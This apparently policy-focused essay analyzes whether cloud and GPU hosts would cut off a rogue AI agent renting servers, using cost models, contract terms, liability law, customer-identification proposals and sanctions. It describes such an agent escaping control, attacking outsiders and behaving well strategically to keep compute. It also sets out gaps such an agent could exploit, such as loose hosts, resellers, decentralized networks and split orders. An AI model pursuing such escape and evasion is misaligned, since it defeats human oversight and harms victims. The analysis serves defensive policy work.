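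When other customers are waiting for capacity, a 0.5 percent suspicion that a customer is a rogue agent is enough to justify removing it. In April 2026, when hourly H100s were sold out, a provider could have removed the agent on a weak suspicion, but the same provider might have wanted proof by December if it had idle machines. Real companies act more slowly than the formula implies, because someone has to notice the grounds for suspicion and take responsibility for acting on them.

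Suppose the agent starts attacking outsiders, and answering their complaints costs the provider $5 an hour. That cost alone would raise the provider's expected harm to only $10, so it would keep the customer. But the complaints are also evidence that the customer is a rogue agent. If they are ten times as likely with a rogue agent as with an ordinary customer, the provider's estimate of the probability that this customer is one rises from 5 to about 34 percent, which is enough to justify removal. In this example, the damage to the victims affects the decision mainly because it is evidence of the risk to the provider.

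The results depend heavily on the $10 million figure for the possible loss. If it were $2 million, a confirmed rogue agent would cost the provider $20 an hour on average, and keeping the agent on an otherwise idle server would be more profitable than removing it. Small hosts may reason this way because they can't lose more than they own. A host worth $500,000 that faced the same 1 percent risk would expect to lose at most $5 an hour, but at the cheapest H100 price, removal is profitable only if the expected loss exceeds $7.54 an hour.

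An agent that is officially identified but has harmed nobody is the hardest case to predict. After a long record of good behavior, the provider might cut its estimate of the danger from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, an expected cost of $10 an hour, and would then expect to profit from keeping the agent. But good behavior should reassure the provider less than it would from an ordinary customer, because an agent that wanted to keep its server would have reason to behave well until it no longer needed it. The provider might also remove a profitable agent because its staff or a government objected.

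## Laws and contracts that change the provider's decision

Removing a rogue agent that pays its bills and has harmed nobody may cost the provider money. Contracts determine whether the provider is allowed to remove it anyway. Laws can change the amounts in the decision rule, mainly the harm the provider expects to bear (*L*) and the cost of finding, checking and removing the customer (*E*).

### Power to cut off a harmless agent

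Under its June 2026 customer agreement, AWS can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or anyone else, could expose AWS to liability, or could be fraudulent. AWS could therefore suspend a rogue agent's account before the agent attacked anyone. It would still need reasonable grounds, and knowing only that software controls the account might not be enough, since many lawful customers run AI agents.

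Customers also promise that they can legally enter into contracts and that their registration details are accurate. An AI system generally can't make a contract in its own name, so an agent that opened its own account has probably broken the first promise, and the second too if it posed as a person. AWS can suspend a customer for a material breach and terminate immediately if the customer can't fix it. An agent presumably couldn't fix its lack of legal status. If a human sponsor opened the account truthfully, AWS would have to rely on the security risk instead.

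AWS can also terminate any customer for any reason with 30 days' notice, but this would give a rogue agent about 60 days to move. The agent could keep running during the notice period. For 30 days after that, AWS lets a customer who has paid in full retrieve stored data, which would include the model's weights. AWS doesn't promise this retrieval period when it terminates for cause or at a government's request, even without a court order.

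San Francisco Compute, a smaller seller that runs an online marketplace for GPU rentals, has even more freedom. Its *Terms of Service*, last updated in November 2025, let it end any customer's access with 10 days' notice. It can do so without notice if a government asks or if it decides, "in its sole discretion", that the customer is violating its terms. It accepts no liability for suspending customers, who still owe their fees. It may also monitor customers' data to check that they follow the rules, whereas AWS promises not to access customers' content except to provide its services or comply with the law. RunPod, another GPU host, could terminate a customer at any time without cause, according to ConductAtlas' *Runpod Right to Terminate Without Cause* (2026), which quotes terms dated March 2026.

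None of the quoted clauses mentions rogue AI agents. San Francisco Compute bans cryptocurrency mining, even though its customers pay in advance or by card.

These contracts also limit what the provider pays for removing a customer by mistake. AWS excludes liability for lost profits and caps other damages at what the customer paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months. A customer who had rented the illustrative $36-an-hour GPU server for 1,000 hours could recover at most $36,000. Even if one removal in ten were a mistake and each mistake led to the maximum payout, this would add only $4,000 to the cost of each correct removal, or $4 an hour over 1,000 hours, and the real figure is probably far lower.

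These contracts thus let providers cut off a paying rogue agent that has harmed nobody, but they don't require it.

### Liability and the advantage of not knowing

In the United States, Section 230 keeps *L* low. It bars most civil claims that treat an internet service as the publisher of someone else's information, but not federal criminal charges. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the protection continues even after a victim complains. A host that learns of illegal content can therefore often leave it up without becoming liable to the victim.

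It is less clear how Section 230 applies to a rogue agent. Breaking into a computer is not publishing, so the law may not protect a host whose customer does it. The law also defines the source of the information as a "person or entity", and courts may have to decide whether an AI system with no owner counts as either. But a victim who got past Section 230 would still have to show that the host was at fault. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case about terrorists' use of social media, the Supreme Court found that communication services have no general duty to cut off customers after discovering that those customers use the service for illegal ends. An American host that merely rents a server to a rogue agent therefore probably faces little risk of liability to the agent's victims.

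Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which is also in force, a host is not liable for illegal content it stores for a customer if it doesn't know about the content. Once it knows, it loses this protection unless it acts quickly to remove the content or disable access to it. Hosts must also give people a way to report illegal content, and a sufficiently precise report counts as knowledge. These rules apply to hosts of any size, including foreign companies that serve customers in the EU.

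Model weights stolen from a developer might well count as illegal content. Weights that the developer published for anyone to use probably would not, even if a copy of the model were renting servers on its own. No law appears to require a host to remove an AI agent merely because nobody is responsible for it.

Making a provider liable for a small share of the damage can be enough to change its decision. The customer in the earlier example did $1,000 of damage an hour to outsiders but cost the provider only $5 an hour, below the $32.50 threshold for idle capacity. If victims could recover 3 percent of the damage from the provider, its losses would rise to $35 an hour, and it would save money by removing the customer.

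If the provider owes that 3 percent only once it knows about the abuse, it again has a reason not to look. The Digital Services Act partly addresses this, since a host doesn't lose its protection merely because it investigates in good faith, but whatever it finds still counts as knowledge. The Act also forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor, so a host can legally wait for reports. An outsider can give the host this knowledge by sending a precise report, but must first find out which host to send it to.

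Another option is to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have done this for providers' reports on the training of large AI models. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, its definition of knowledge included awareness of a high probability, which officials could infer from willful blindness. Applied to abuse, this standard would cover a host that ignored credible warnings about a customer, but probably not one that received none.

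AWS requires customers to cover its losses and legal fees if third parties make claims over their use of the service. This promise is valuable when it comes from an established company, but a rogue agent might have only the money in its wallet. If liability rules became stricter, an anonymous agent would therefore be a riskier customer than a company that caused the same damage.

### Identifying customers

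The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, would have required US infrastructure providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The Commerce Department could have barred particular foreign customers, or customers from particular countries, if they used American servers for cyberattacks. Companies that responded to an earlier consultation said providers normally collected an email address and a payment method before opening an account, but had no common standard beyond that.

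Identifying customers reduces *E*, because a provider that knows who a customer is can investigate complaints more cheaply and is less likely to remove an honest business by mistake. It can also stop an AI agent from becoming a customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that models could not reliably pass identity checks. But an agent with a human sponsor would not need to pass them, because the sponsor could show a genuine passport.

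The proposal also included significant civil and criminal penalties for violations, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. These penalties would have raised *L* for a provider that skipped the checks.

The hosting industry objected strongly to the cost. The department estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. But the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud and hosting companies, cited a survey in which banks took 31 to 210 days and spent $500 to $4,500 to review a customer. It added that providers would in practice have to check everybody, because anyone on the internet might be foreign.

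| Cost of a check | Per hour over 1,000 hours | Share of income from the $36 GPU server | Share of income from a 13-cent server without GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $39 | $0.04 | 0.1% | 30% |
| $500 | $0.50 | 1.4% | 385% |
| $4,500 | $4.50 | 12.5% | 3,462% |

The bank figures are probably too high for this purpose, because banks often have to trace the owners of complicated companies and the sources of their money. But even at the department's estimate, the checks would be a heavy burden for hosts of cheap servers, while most GPU hosts could afford them. This favors a rule that covers only GPU rentals, although most of the cyberattacks the department worried about don't need GPUs.

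The coalition also doubted that the checks would work, quoting a presidential advisory committee's 2023 conclusion that they would be unlikely to reduce foreign attackers' abuse of American infrastructure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, preferred programs that deter abuse through good security practice. The proposal would have exempted providers with an approved program of this kind. Such a program might be more useful against rogue agents than checking passports, because it would apply after customers signed up.

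The law firm Akin Gump, in *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, expected a final rule that would impose new obligations. No final rule appears to have followed. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI rules based on a March 2025 copy, lists the proposal as not yet enacted. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, but not the 2021 order from his first term, which called for the identity checks.

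Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed an AI-specific scheme in which providers would identify companies that rented very large amounts of computing and confirm that each was a legitimate legal entity. Providers would also find out who ultimately owned these companies, ask what the computing was for, and watch for use that didn't match. They would report high-risk customers to the government, including some whose funding was unclear. A footnote discusses an AI model that behaves like a computer worm, seeking more computing to copy itself.

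But their threshold would exclude almost any rogue agent. They suggested starting at the amount of computing used to train models like GPT-4, which they put at about $50 million. At $36 an hour, a customer would take about 158 years to spend that much. They chose a high threshold to spare ordinary customers, and they were concerned with training new models rather than running existing ones. They also mentioned a two-tier version, in which only the largest customers would get a thorough check but every customer would get a light one, which might stop a rogue agent.

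California's legislature passed similar duties in 2024 as part of SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The operator of a large computing cluster would have had to record a customer's identity, purpose and means of payment when the customer used enough computing to train one of the expensive models the bill covered. The operator would also have had to be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models. This would have lowered *E* by making providers prepare for shutdowns in advance.

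The bill defined a cluster as machines with a combined capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them, or fewer at lower precision. An agent renting eight chips would have fallen far below that threshold. California's later AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 without these duties.

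### Sanctions on hosts

A penalty changes a provider's decision only if the provider expects to pay it. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators barely enforced banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and reporting rose sharply.

Governments have recently sanctioned bulletproof hosts. In July 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian host Aeza Group, whose customers included ransomware gangs and sellers of stolen data. In November, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned another Russian host, Media Land. The US sanctions freeze any assets the hosts have in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with them. The hosts lose customers and suppliers, and a network carrier or payment company that keeps serving them risks penalties.

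Within weeks of being sanctioned, Aeza began moving its internet addresses to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain, to hide. The Treasury sanctioned Hypercore too in November. The sanctions on Aeza evidently disrupted its business, since it would otherwise have had no reason to move, but they did not close it. Their effect on the amount of crime is unclear.

The two hosts had knowingly served criminals for years. An ordinary provider that unknowingly rents a server to one rogue agent has almost no chance of being sanctioned, so its *L* hardly changes. Sanctions would matter more to a host that advertised servers for rogue agents, or refused to disconnect one after a government had identified it.

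### Making removal easier

Governments could also make removal cheaper for the provider or reduce its doubt about whether a customer should be removed. The most useful step would probably be an official notice from an office that had already checked the facts. AWS and San Francisco Compute can both terminate a customer immediately at a government's request, so they would need no new contract terms to act on the notice. It would save part of the $500 review cost, but mainly it would make the provider much more certain that the customer was a rogue agent.

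No office appears to be responsible for warning cloud providers that an escaped AI model is running on their servers. SB 53 requires large AI developers to report certain incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, including a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The law doesn't require the office to warn the company whose servers the model is using, and developers might not have to report an escaped model that had hurt nobody. A notice system would also need a reliable way to confirm who sent each notice. Criminals have used hacked police email accounts to send technology companies fake emergency requests for customer data, and they could similarly send fake notices to try to have a competitor's servers shut down.

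Providers could also warn one another. Egan and Heim saw this as a way to catch customers who split a large order among several companies, but noted that American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share. They wanted the government to publish guidance, and noted that antitrust officials had already said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem. Private set intersection lets two companies identify their common customers without revealing the rest. A rogue agent could open its next account under a different name, so warnings would have to include something harder to change, such as the source of its money.

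A 2015 US law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. It covers sharing a warning but not disconnecting a customer. The law lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress then revived it for short periods, so providers can't rely on it for long-term planning.

San Francisco Compute's terms already let the marketplace cut customers off at its sole discretion and keep their money. A law protecting providers from lawsuits over good-faith shutdowns would add little for a host with terms like these. It might help in countries where courts don't enforce such terms, but it would leave honest customers with even less protection than they have now.

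Compensation would directly offset the margin a provider loses by removing a paying customer. In the earlier example, where an identified rogue agent exposed the provider to a possible $2 million loss, the expected harm was $20 an hour, and removal was profitable only if that harm exceeded $32.50 an hour. A payment of $12,500 would cover the difference for 1,000 hours, which is very little for a government that thinks the agent is dangerous. However, a host that expected compensation might become less careful about whom it accepted, or might wait for an official notice before removing a customer it already suspected. A government could limit this problem by paying only hosts that followed basic sign-up rules and acted within hours of the notice.

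No government appears to offer such payments, and compensation and a special shutdown immunity are only ideas.

### One willing seller

An agent can still run if one company accepts it, even after ten others turn it away. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that attackers already move quickly to replacement servers and that foreign resellers might not track who their customers are. The table shows which sellers or customers each measure would miss.

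| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Effect on the decision | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clauses | In force | Keep *E* low | Hosts that choose not to use them |
| EU hosting rules | In force | Raise *L* after a precise report | Hosts without EU business, agents doing nothing illegal |
| Commerce Department identity checks | Proposed in 2024, apparently never finalized | Lower *E*, block some sign-ups | Foreign hosts that don't resell American capacity |
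| Egan and Heim's scheme | Proposed in 2023 | Lowers *E* for the largest customers | Small GPU rentals |
| SB 1047's cluster duties | Vetoed in 2024 | Would have lowered *E* | Smaller clusters and customers |
| Sanctions on hosts | In force | Raise *L* for hosts and their suppliers | Hosts that officials haven't identified |
| Compensation | Only an idea | Replaces lost margin | Hosts that ignore the notice |

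Suppose an agent can apply to 200 hosts, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of refusing it. The chance that at least one accepts is still 87 percent. But an agent that succeeds will have applied to about 70 hosts on average, compared with two if each host had only a 50 percent chance of refusing. Strict sign-up checks at most hosts would therefore slow the agent down and give many companies a chance to notice it, unless it applied to all of them at once. The host that accepts may also have too few GPUs for the agent to run many copies of itself.

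Resellers and marketplaces make it harder to decide who should check customers. AWS forbids customers to resell its services, while San Francisco Compute's customers may resell unused GPU time with its permission. In RunPod's Community Cloud, independent hosts rent machines to customers. According to ConductAtlas' *Community Cloud No-Warranty and No-Support Disclaimer*, RunPod does not consider itself a party to these transactions. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *Vast.ai*, complain that another marketplace generally gives only the underlying provider's location. If the law puts the duty on whoever owns the machine, it may fall on a small business that never deals with the customer. The marketplace would be a better choice because it controls the accounts.

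Fully decentralized networks may have no company in that position. The Digital Chamber (2024), a blockchain trade group, told the Commerce Department that providers on such networks may have no direct relationship with their customers, and that those that do are often small and lack the resources of ordinary cloud companies. These are good reasons to doubt that identity checks would work on decentralized networks, but they also suggest that an agent that failed the checks elsewhere would go there.

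The United States has some influence over foreign hosts because most of them want American-designed chips. Egan and Heim suggested that the US could ultimately refuse to export chips to countries and companies that didn't adopt identity checks, though they preferred diplomacy. In March 2026, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Those permits could have included conditions on whom the buyer rented to. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the bill still needed the Senate's approval at that point. It would extend export controls to people who use restricted chips over the internet. The bill is aimed mainly at China and would affect a rogue agent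 only if the agent fell into a restricted category of user.

Wider reach also inconveniences lawful customers more. The Consumer Choice Center (2024), an advocacy group, argued that the Commerce proposal would put personal data at risk and push most Americans to stop using domestic services. The second claim is probably exaggerated, since people routinely show identification to open a bank account. But passport copies kept by every small host would attract thieves, and some people, such as dissidents who run websites critical of a government, have good reasons to rent a server anonymously.

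A provider that introduced strict checks when its competitors did not would also lose business. If it had 10,000 customers renting servers at $36 an hour and 1 percent of them left for a competitor with looser checks, it would lose $3,200 an hour in margin while their servers stood idle. A rule that covered all its competitors would reduce this loss, which is one reason a large provider might support regulation requiring checks that it wouldn't introduce by itself. By 2023, Microsoft had already called for customer identification, according to Egan and Heim.

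A narrower rule could apply only to GPU rentals above a monthly bill of, for example, $5,000. This would exempt bloggers, students and most small software companies but still cover an agent that rented eight H100s at the cheapest hosts for about $8,000 a month. It would miss a smaller model running on one GPU for about $1,000 a month, and an agent that split a larger order among several hosts.
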